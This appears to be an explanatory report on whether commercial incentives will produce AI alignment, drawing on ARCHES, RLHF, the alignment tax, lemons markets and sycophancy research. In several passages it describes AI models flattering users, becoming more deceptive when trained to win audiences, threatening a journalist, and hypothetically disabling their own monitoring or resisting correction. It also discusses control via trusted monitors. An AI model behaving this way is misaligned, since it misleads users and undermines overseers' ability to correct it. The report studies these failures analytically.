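# Will market incentives solve AI alignment? Competition and cooperation among firms and governments

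## What the question is and who is building strong AI

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the person or institution it serves wants. A chatbot that promises a refund its owner never offered is misaligned, and so is a coding assistant that deletes the tests it should have passed. Customers do not want to pay for systems that behave this way, so companies that sell AI have a commercial incentive to work on alignment. Whether that incentive is sufficient matters most for strong AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. A small number of private companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They compete for customers and capital, while governments buy from them, regulate them and compete with one another.

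The question in its present form dates from May 2020, when Andrew Critch and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report on how technical research might lower the chance of human extinction. Critch was a mathematician at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, and Krueger was a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal. *ARCHES* covers twenty-nine directions of AI research, considering how each could help humanity survive and how each could backfire (Critch and Krueger 2020). Critch and Krueger wanted researchers who already took the possibility of extinction from AI seriously to think about it in technical detail, because no technical research agenda they knew of discussed it at length. They did not try to show that extinction was likely.

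Critch and Krueger's central concept is prepotent AI, meaning technology that, once deployed, would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that no group of people could then stop, even if everyone agreed to. A system would not need to match people at everything to be prepotent. Very fast self-replication or great skill at manipulating governments might be enough. Critch and Krueger held that the AI systems of 2020 posed no existential risk, so they were concerned about future systems.

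### Alignment, safety and existential safety

Later that year, Critch (2020) objected in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that people who worry about AI use three terms almost interchangeably. He defined each one separately.

Critch uses "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. He distinguishes between a system that tries to do this (intent alignment) and one that succeeds (impact alignment). A tax assistant that tries to prepare a correct return but misreads a form is intent aligned but not impact aligned. Safety means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, from a driverless car hitting a cyclist to much larger harms. Existential safety means preventing AI from posing risks at least as grave as human extinction. ARCHES had used a narrower threshold, literal extinction, on the grounds that people can agree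 more easily on whether humans still exist than on which other futures would be equally bad.

Existential safety is therefore a special case of safety, though an odd one. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch explained that safety normally concerns acute events, which happen at a particular place and time, whereas ruining a planet may take years and involve many parties, none of whom intends it. He also said that before about 2018, researchers found it awkward to mention extinction, so they said "AI safety" instead. This muddled the vocabulary, and some ended up insisting that keeping driverless cars from crashing was not really AI safety.

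Alignment is different in kind from both. A system can do exactly what its owner wants even when the owner wants something terrible, or something harmless in itself with side effects that hurt other people.

Some writers use "alignment" much more broadly, to mean AI technology as a whole turning out well for humanity as a whole. In that sense, the question about markets also covers poverty, war and the distribution of wealth. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, pressed Critch on this point. Critch granted that a failure to align the whole AI economy would be a failure of alignment in the broad sense. But he objected that using the term this way invites a long argument about whose values count, and people can agree to avoid extinction without settling that argument.

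### One or many people, one or many systems

ARCHES treats the use of AI as people delegating tasks to machines. Critch and Krueger sort the cases by the number of people, then by the number of AI systems. Critch began using labels for these cases in a course he taught at Berkeley in 2018, after he noticed that his students kept switching between them without realising it.

Driverless cars illustrate all four cases. A commuter who tells her own car to take her to work is a single/single case, with one person and one system. A taxi company that runs a fleet of such cars is single/multi, because an institution counts as one "person" if it is organised well enough to give consistent instructions. Four strangers who share one driverless taxi and want to go to different places are multi/single. The case is multi/multi when the fleets of two rival companies meet at a junction with passengers in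 every car. Critch's example of this is a peace treaty between Uber's cars and Waymo's. He thought it one of the easier multi/multi cases because a country can impose rules on every car it allows on its roads; no comparable authority exists between countries.

Single/single alignment is the problem of getting one AI system to do what one person wants, such as getting a self-driving car to take a commuter where she asked to go. Most technical work on alignment has started with this case because it is the simplest, and because a person who cannot direct one system has little hope of directing many.

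Critch and Krueger doubt that any powerful system would stay in the single/single case for long. More people would become involved in controlling it, because outsiders would want a share and its makers might disagree over how to use it. The number of systems would also grow, since the makers would have a reason to sell copies and rivals would have a reason to reproduce what they had seen. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis.

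### What Critch expected industry to solve

In the podcast, released in September 2020, Critch said he expected companies to work hard on single/single alignment because nobody can sell a product that ignores its user. Netflix once ran a public contest for a better way to predict which films its customers would like, and Critch counted that as an alignment problem. He also expected companies to work on robustness, the ability of a system to keep working when conditions change, as when a car trained on dry roads has to drive in rain. He saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would forget about it.

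Critch thought that transparency, which lets engineers see why a system behaves as it does, was not yet profitable, but he expected it to become so, along with fairness and accountability. He described the problems that would remain after these as "stuff that the global capitalism never got to." His main example was getting AI systems that belong to different parties to cooperate. Perry suggested that the remaining problems were about companies and governments competing with one another using very strong AI. Critch agreed, but changed "competing" to "competing and cooperating."

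Three ideas from economics and strategy explain why market incentives could leave part of the alignment problem unsolved. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. Critch gives the example of Alice, whose car gets her to work on time but pollutes the air for everyone, including her. Her own share of the harm is too small to change her mind, even when the total harm outweighs her gain. A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who have not paid. Human survival is a nearly pure example, and ARCHES quotes a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny saying that a person who invests in reducing extinction risk sees no perceptible return. Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to trade safety for speed because rivals may get ahead. Critch and Krueger point out that teams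 can give in to this pressure even when all of them understand the danger.

### The companies and the governments around them

In late 2026, the main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and they compete with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google and Meta can fund AI from their large advertising businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI and raising money from investors, so the commercial pressure is easiest to see in their accounts.

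The market Critch was talking about has grown very quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). The sum tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion for OpenAI and about $17 billion for Anthropic. Part of that gap comes from accounting differences, because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

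OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter when it took in a record $10 billion, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million. Investors have still backed both companies. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and its market value reached $1.8 trillion after the first day of trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

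Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on a Wall Street Journal report, relays that OpenAI has promised to buy roughly $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade, and that its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before. It also relays data from OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses access to many companies' models. Of the money businesses spent there on OpenAI and Anthropic models, OpenAI's share rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it launched GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenRouter's customers may switch more readily than most, but if the pattern holds more widely, buyers can change suppliers within weeks, which gives developers equally strong reasons to please them and to hurry.

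Governments play several roles in this market. The United States buys AI from some of these companies, and in 2022 it began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. China's government promotes and regulates its developers. The European Union passed a general law on AI in 2024, and Britain runs a state institute that tests frontier models.

### Three claims in one

People who say that the market will solve alignment usually assert three things together:

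1. Companies will make AI systems do what their customers want.
2. If every system does what its customer wants, humanity will be safe from extinction and from harms of comparable weight.
3. Companies will finish the necessary work in time, at the speed that competition sets.

This report calls them the demand claim, the sufficiency claim and the timing claim. A person can accept some of them and reject others. Critch largely accepts the demand claim but rejects the sufficiency claim. Someone else might accept both and still think that rivalry leaves too little time.

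Critch states the demand claim in two ways. At some points in the podcast he says that companies will not neglect single/single alignment, and at others he says that commercial incentives will solve most of it. These claims differ, because a problem can attract a great deal of money and stay unsolved. He gives robustness as an example of a problem no company would forget, but in the same answer he admits that nobody fully knows its principles, since otherwise driverless cars would already have existed.

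Critch's worry about the sufficiency claim is that AI systems that each serve their owner well may still do harm together. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the November post. He argued that if single/single alignment works, it works for organisations as well as individuals, so firms and governments can use aligned AI to do what they already do. AI systems that represent particular people could also bargain for them in markets and democracies. He agreed that many serious problems would remain, and asked which of them called for technical research. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful agent does not automatically make a society healthier, and might only speed it towards a destructive outcome.

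Each side can point to a historical example. ARCHES contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. In the flash crash, competing firms' trading programs interacted in ways that surprised the firms. Neither case is similar enough to strong AI to settle much, because governments had years to act on the ozone layer, and the crash was a financial event from which markets recovered.

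The timing claim depends partly on how companies decide when to release a product, which Critch and Christiano also disagreed about. Critch thinks that companies, roughly speaking, release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so better reliability research brings the release date forward without making the released product more reliable. Christiano proposed that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system once its combined reliability and speed are high enough. Better reliability research would then yield products that are more reliable and somewhat slower, and the public would get part of the benefit as safety. Critch applied his view to alignment in general. He argued that a company cannot sell a powerful system it cannot direct, so success at single/single alignment allows the system to be released, and that by then there is no time left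 to prepare multi/multi solutions.

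## The argument that profit will pay for alignment

The demand claim concerns the products that people buy now. The optimistic case goes further and holds that the work companies do to please today's customers will also keep strong AI under control. It has four premises:

1. Buyers pay more for AI that does what they ask.
2. The methods that achieve this also keep stronger systems under control.
3. Failures appear early, while they are still small enough to fix.
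4. Companies have the time and money to fix them, and will use both.

Several of the people discussed here defend parts of this argument, but none defends all of it. The argument could still hold if today's methods stop working on stronger systems, because companies can invent new ones. But it would then depend entirely on companies noticing the failure in time and on somebody paying to fix it.

### Why anyone would pay

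Critch supported his forecast with some history. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, he dated the concept of AI alignment to 2002 and said that academics neglected it for years because AI made little money. Interest grew, he said, once companies could sell systems that learned people's preferences. His rough test for whether a topic had reached that stage was whether companies advertised jobs for specialists in it, and in 2020 he saw no advertisements for transparency engineers. He concluded that an extra researcher adds little to humanity's chances of survival by finding an idea that a company would have paid someone to find anyway.

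Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023) that the market had already begun to reward safety. Belfield pointed to the six months that OpenAI spent on safety work before it released GPT-4. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Companies that released models less carefully had to withdraw them and could no longer earn money from them. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta took down Galactica after three days in 2022 because it made up academic papers. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) similarly argues that building in safety at the design stage helps to widen adoption.

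Belfield's two figures reflect different incentives. A factual answer pleases the customer who asked, while a refusal annoys that customer but protects the company from scandal. One of Belfield's examples also suggests that the penalty for bad behaviour can be mild. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on GPT-4, declared its love for a journalist and later threatened them. Microsoft kept it on the market and limited the number of messages users could exchange with it.

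Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, expected the pressure to come from society as much as from customers. In *Want to win the AGI race?*, he argued that a company will not be able to release a very powerful system while serious experts and politicians think it might run out of control. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly what strong AI means here.) He compared the situation to the Covid pandemic, when the public seemed to ignore the danger in February 2020 but the United States locked down a few weeks later. He expected the response to AI to be clumsy too, but severe enough to block releases. Even if public alarm would block a company's product in only half of all plausible futures, a convincing solution to alignment is worth a great deal of money to that company. He saw an early sign of such alarm in 2023, when the Bing chatbot's misbehaviour reached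 the front page of the New York Times.

Aschenbrenner's argument is hard to use as support for the view that the market will handle alignment unprompted, because he wrote it to persuade companies to spend more. He thought that nobody was working seriously enough on aligning systems more capable than people. He also noted that if alignment methods become a competitive advantage, companies may keep them as trade secrets, leaving their rivals' systems less safe.

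### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Suppose aligning a model costs $5 million and brings in $8 million more from customers. A company that cares only about profit will do the work. If it brings in only $3 million more, the company has a reason to skip the work, and a rival that skips it can charge less.

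A negative alignment tax removes the difficulty because the aligned system is cheaper, quicker to build or better at its job than the unaligned one. Even companies with no interest in safety would then choose alignment without a regulator requiring it.

The size of the alignment tax depends on what the buyer means by "aligned". Making a model follow instructions might more than pay for itself, but showing that it has no hidden aims might be very expensive. A company can't use evidence of a negative tax on the first task to estimate the cost of the second.

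### Training on human feedback

The best historical test of this argument is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and companies throughout the industry then adopted it. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the version that led to ChatGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet. It might answer a question or produce more questions of the same kind.

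The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model then produced between four and nine answers to each of many further requests, and the contractors ranked them. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a wider gap moves the chance towards certainty.
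3. The first model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the first model to score higher. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from the version that had imitated the contractors, since a model can otherwise find strange text that scores well and reads badly.

Ouyang and colleagues called the result InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preference. The additional training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

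For following instructions, then, the alignment tax was strongly negative, because a company could please its users more with a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. There was some tax on other abilities, since InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. They also found that InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to, because it had become better at following instructions.

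Human feedback alone had tended to make models overcautious. Belfield describes a partial remedy that OpenAI later added for GPT-4. Automated classifiers checked the model's answers against a set of rules and rewarded it for refusing harmful requests, or answering harmless ones, in the right way.

Whether this history supports the optimists depends on what the work did for safety as well as for sales. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, answered critics who said it had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano thought the acceleration was small. He argued that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would soon have adopted RLHF without help from safety researchers. He defended the early work as a first step, saying that researchers needed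 the simplest version running before they could study its harder failures. But he did not count every improvement in RLHF as progress on alignment.

Christiano was judging his own work, and nobody can test what would have happened after 2017 without it. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, as his defence assumes, its inventors did little harm by hastening it, but they also contributed less than they appeared to. Critch would say the same about a researcher who joins the field now.

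### What competition does for a user with biased assistants

A buyer may never find a fully aligned AI system, because every seller has its own interests. Natalie Collina and colleagues prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) that, under some conditions, she can do almost as well by consulting several imperfectly aligned systems.

Collina and colleagues model a user who must choose an action without knowing some relevant fact about the world. Several AI providers each know something about that fact, and each has its own preferences over what she does. The providers first settle how their systems will converse, and then the user talks to the systems and acts. Collina and colleagues ask how well she does in equilibrium, where no provider could do better by changing its system while the others keep theirs the same.

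The main condition is that the user's preferences lie close to a weighted average of the providers' preferences. Write u(a, s) for the value to the user of action a when the facts are s, and vᵢ(a, s) for its value to provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, such that

u(a, s) ≈ w₁v₁(a, s) + w₂v₂(a, s) + … + wₖvₖ(a, s)

for every action and every state of the facts.

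For example, a patient might be choosing between drugs A and B with two assistants, one from each drug's maker. Each maker cares about the patient's health, but adds a bonus b when she picks its own drug and subtracts b when she picks the rival's. Giving each maker's preferences a weight of one half cancels the biases and leaves exactly the patient's own preferences.

This protects her because her gain from learning a fact is a weighted average of the two makers' gains. Suppose both assistants hide a fact that would lead her to a better choice. If she would gain from learning it, at least one maker would gain too, so that maker does better by telling her. This works only if a single provider can tell her enough to find her best action. Collina and colleagues also prove versions with weaker requirements, including one for a user who tries several assistants and then settles on the best.

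Diversity among providers makes the condition easier to meet, but the condition fails when all of them share a bias. Suppose both drug makers want the patient to keep paying for some drug when she needs none. Every weighted average of their preferences then has the same bias toward a purchase, and adding a third drug company that shares it does not help. AI companies could share a bias because they all profit from longer use, or because they train their models on similar data and ratings. The theorem's guarantee also covers only the user, not other people affected by her choice.

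For strong AI, the most worrying shared bias would be one that no company intended. For example, if several systems had each learned to avoid being corrected, a user could consult all of them and still not find out. Competition protects users from such a bias only if the companies' systems fail in different ways.

### Whether today's methods carry over

RLHF depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. They usually can when the task is a polite email or a short summary. Aschenbrenner's counterexample is a model that proposes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for any person to follow. A rater can check whether the program seems to run, but not whether it does something harmful under rare conditions, so ratings cannot train that behaviour away.

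Customers pay for work they judge to be good, so companies have a reason to train AI systems on those judgements. This training produces good work when customers judge well, but when they don't, it can produce work that only looks good. Flattery is a familiar, small example. A company could therefore improve its product every quarter without learning anything about how to control a system it cannot check.

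Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful than this. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah said that catastrophic misalignment was plausible enough to justify spending his career on it, but that no argument had convinced him to expect it by default. Companies were training models by reinforcement learning on tasks that lasted a week at most. He thought a model trained this way should learn to collect rewards within the task and would have no obvious reason to form ambitious plans that run for years. He also thought that researchers could already make progress on supervising systems more capable than themselves. Wiblin objected that success with current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones. Shah's argument about training also depends on the tasks staying short, and customers have good reason to want AI that can handle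 longer ones.

One of Shah's examples shows how quickly a method can go out of date. Two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of including alignment papers in a model's training text so that it could later help with alignment research. By 2025 the prevailing view was closer to the opposite, because a model might learn from such text how to play a malicious AI or, if it was misaligned, which safeguards it would have to evade. Shah took this as a reason for companies not to bind themselves to particular methods. It is also a reason to doubt that a method will remain useful just because it seems sensible now.

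AI control is a different approach that needs less carry-over. It limits the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker but more trusted model monitor its work. Shah expected that in the medium term, arguments based on control would be the main case for Gemini's safety against misalignment, at least when Google uses Gemini internally. He said Redwood Research's work on control had helped his team more than any other outside research. Redwood is a nonprofit, so an idea Google now plans to rely on came partly from outside the market.

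The premise that current methods carry over is the weakest of the four. RLHF shows that commercial alignment methods can scale a long way as long as people can still judge the results. Optimists have reasons to hope that such methods will keep working once people can't, but there is no comparable track record to support this.

### Whether failures come early and small

Optimists who concede this can still argue that trial and error will solve the problem. The best-known version of this argument is in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019. Shah, then a doctoral student, gave what he called an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who focus on humanity's long-term future. He expected AI to improve gradually, so systems would fail in smaller ways before they could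 fail catastrophically, and researchers would fix the causes. As an example, he cited the large amount of research that followed the discovery that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. He thought companies were right to keep using the systems in the meantime because the benefits outweighed the harm.

Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, asked about failures that people misread. Shah thought that a catastrophe would almost certainly involve an AI deceiving people. He would be very surprised if no earlier system had been caught doing so, though he admitted he had no particular argument that this could not happen. His 90% estimate covered only AI that pursues goals in conflict with ours. He mentioned separately that people might gradually hand control of the economy to AI systems without any deception.

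The economist Robin Hanson went further and thought it was too early to do much. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he compared AI safety research to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He argued that problems are easier to solve once they take a concrete form, and that money saved until then buys more. He also rejected the idea that smarter AI must be harder to manage. Economists have long studied the agency problem, in which someone relies on an agent with different interests, and Hanson knew of no finding that it gets worse when the agent is smart. But economists have rarely modelled an agent far more intelligent than the person relying on it, so the lack of such a finding proves little. Hanson's case for waiting assumed that human-level AI was at least a century away and that nobody yet knew how it would fit into the economy.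 Companies now sell AI on a large scale, which by his own reasoning removes much of the case for waiting.

In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) noted that the optimists agreed on gradual progress but disagreed with the pessimists about human behaviour. Pessimists expected developers to patch the visible fault and release the system again. Bergal suggested looking at cases where technology companies had fixed software against their short-term interest, and added that economists or sociologists might answer such questions better than safety researchers. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers she interviewed, held both the optimistic and the pessimistic view. He expected companies to need solutions to broader and broader versions of the alignment problem to make valuable products, but he thought AI researchers cared too much about flashy results and would not concentrate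 on reliability until strong commercial or outside pressure made them.

OpenAI's official approach is to learn from small failures. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, replied that even when progress is fairly smooth, one model can differ from the last in important ways, so that the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. If a company waits for visible harm before it responds to exponential growth, it will respond too late.

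Shah's later remarks partly support Mowshowitz. He told Wiblin that a sudden leap in capability was unlikely, since capability grows fairly smoothly with computing power and labour. But a model's tendency to misbehave is less predictable and could change abruptly even while capability grows gradually, because it depends on details of the last stages of training, where small changes can have large effects. DeepMind therefore tests for some kinds of bad behaviour before every launch.

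### Time, money and competing demands

Companies do pay for this work. Shah said their safety teams are probably the biggest influence on what is actually done, technically, to make AI systems safe. He said DeepMind had funded an AGI safety team since well before he joined, although it did not need to, because safety was part of the mission for which Demis Hassabis and others founded the company. Such spending may continue for years, but it is poor evidence that profit pays for alignment.

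Money was also not the main thing Shah's team lacked. Gemini has to follow instructions, run fast, speak many languages and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at one of them. DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes to the model at a time. It can update the filters around the model more quickly, but filters do not solve every problem. By late 2025, Shah wanted people who could get an obvious improvement into the product more than he wanted people with new ideas. He advised outsiders to treat a company as if it were apathetic, and to show it exactly what to do and why nothing else would suffer. This alignment tax takes the form of delay and demands on engineers' attention, which a larger safety budget only partly relieves.

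AI itself might supply the missing labour. Shah expects that once AI can speed up capabilities research, it will speed up alignment research by about as much, because the two look very similar, provided the company is willing to spend computing power on alignment. The same chips could be serving paying customers or training the next model. He is less hopeful about governance, because it calls for different skills and the people who work on it seem to him less eager to use AI.

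## What buyers can and cannot see

Trial and error works only if somebody notices the errors. The optimistic case relies largely on customers to notice them, with companies learning what to fix from complaints and cancelled subscriptions. But customers can only complain about faults they recognise, and some of the most important faults in AI are hard to recognise.

### Hidden defects in ordinary markets

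Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience qualities, which she discovers in use. She can see the colour of a coat in the shop, but she has to eat tinned tuna to find out how it tastes. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot reliably judge even after using the product. A patient whose surgeon removes her appendix, for example, may never learn whether she needed the operation. A product that people buy mainly for its credence qualities is called a credence good.

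Companies have good reason to provide search qualities, and experience qualities too if they want customers to come back. George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can fail when sellers know about defects that buyers cannot see. Suppose half the used cars on sale are sound and half are defective. A sound car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, and its owner wants at least $8,000 for it. A defective car is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average value, $7,000, so the owners of sound cars keep them. Buyers then realise that only defective cars are left, and the price drops to $4,000 or less. Nobody sells a sound car, although buyers would pay what the owners want if they could identify one.

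An AI developer faces a similar problem when it decides whether to remove a defect that customers cannot see. Suppose the work costs $10 per customer, and customers would pay $30 more for a system they knew to be free of the defect. If they cannot tell, they pay the same either way, and a developer that does the work earns $10 less per customer.

Akerlof also discussed remedies, such as guarantees and brand names. These work less well for AI because the seller may be ignorant too. Someone selling a used car usually knows its faults, so a buyer can treat an offer to pay for repairs as evidence that the car is sound. But a frontier developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will offer the guarantee in good faith. A guarantee also gives buyers little protection against a failure so large that the developer could not pay for the damage.

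### Where AI fits

A business can compare the price and speed of AI models before it buys. Most coding errors show up in use, because the program crashes or gives the wrong result, though a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Users may not recognize flattery even when they read the whole answer. Someone who asks whether her business plan is any good is badly placed to judge whether the praise is deserved, and she probably likes hearing it.

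A tendency to misbehave only in rare or high-stakes conditions is a credence quality for almost any buyer, meaning one they can't judge even after using the product. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 tasks. An office that gives it 2,000 tasks a year has about a 2% chance of seeing this happen in that time. Across a million such offices it happens about 20,000 times a year, so a developer that collects reports from all of them has a fair chance of spotting the problem. But reports can't reveal a failure whose conditions have not yet arisen. If a model would switch off its monitoring as soon as it had the access to do so, its record will show no such failure until somebody gives it that access.

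### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win over an audience that judges only the message. They asked two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to stay truthful.

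For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each wrote down their thoughts and picked the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them picked. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's written thoughts. Finally, they compared each trained model head-to-head with the original model on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception.

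The table gives the results for text feedback. "Deceptive" means misrepresenting the product in the sales job and spreading disinformation in the other two. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Job | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
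| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The figures in the paper's abstract are more dramatic, partly because they are relative increases and partly because some gains are paired with the rise in deception from a different trained model. The absolute changes are mostly small. In sales, Qwen made about nine misleading pitches in 1,024 before training and thirteen after, a difference not much larger than the variation between El and Zou's repeated checks, and it won almost no extra customers. The clearest increase was Qwen's on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled. Llama won more contests on social media with less disinformation, so a model does not have to deceive to win.

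The deceptions were often minor. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

To check one of their simulated results, El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the share in the simulation. That supports the simulated sales gain, but it does not show that people chose those descriptions because they were misleading. The increases in deception also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not.

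Simulated shoppers never receive the watch case, so they cannot find out what it is made of and return it. They also cannot warn other shoppers or sue. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims. A real market should therefore do better than this experiment when buyers discover defects later. The simulation is closer to real conditions for credence qualities, which buyers cannot check even after purchase. It also shows that training on buyers' choices can make a model more deceptive without anyone telling it to deceive.

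### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Researchers have more evidence from real users about sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or praises a user who needed to hear something else. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

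OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the update was sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

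Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals were clearly different from the ones the company wanted. In its published specification, OpenAI instructs its models not to be sycophantic.

Optimists can fairly point out that OpenAI fixed the problem within days. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. But customer approval had helped cause the problem, first as a training signal and then as the reason to release the model. The flattery was also extreme enough to become news. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, said that several journalists had contacted him about it. Milder flattery attracts less attention, and people may mistake it for good advice.

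### Whether users prefer flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common this milder flattery is. They compared answers from 11 leading models with human answers to the same requests for advice, and found that the models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

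In their most realistic experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. They set up half of the systems to affirm the user's actions and half to disapprove of them. People who talked to the affirming system were afterward about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some participants called flattering systems "objective" or "fair." Cheng and colleagues concluded that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

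The experiment compares flattery only with disapproval, so it leaves open how people would respond to a more neutral assistant. Two later studies help answer this. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system without telling them which was which. Of these, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one, usually because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging system were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Cheng and Lee also worked on this study, so it is not an independent replication.

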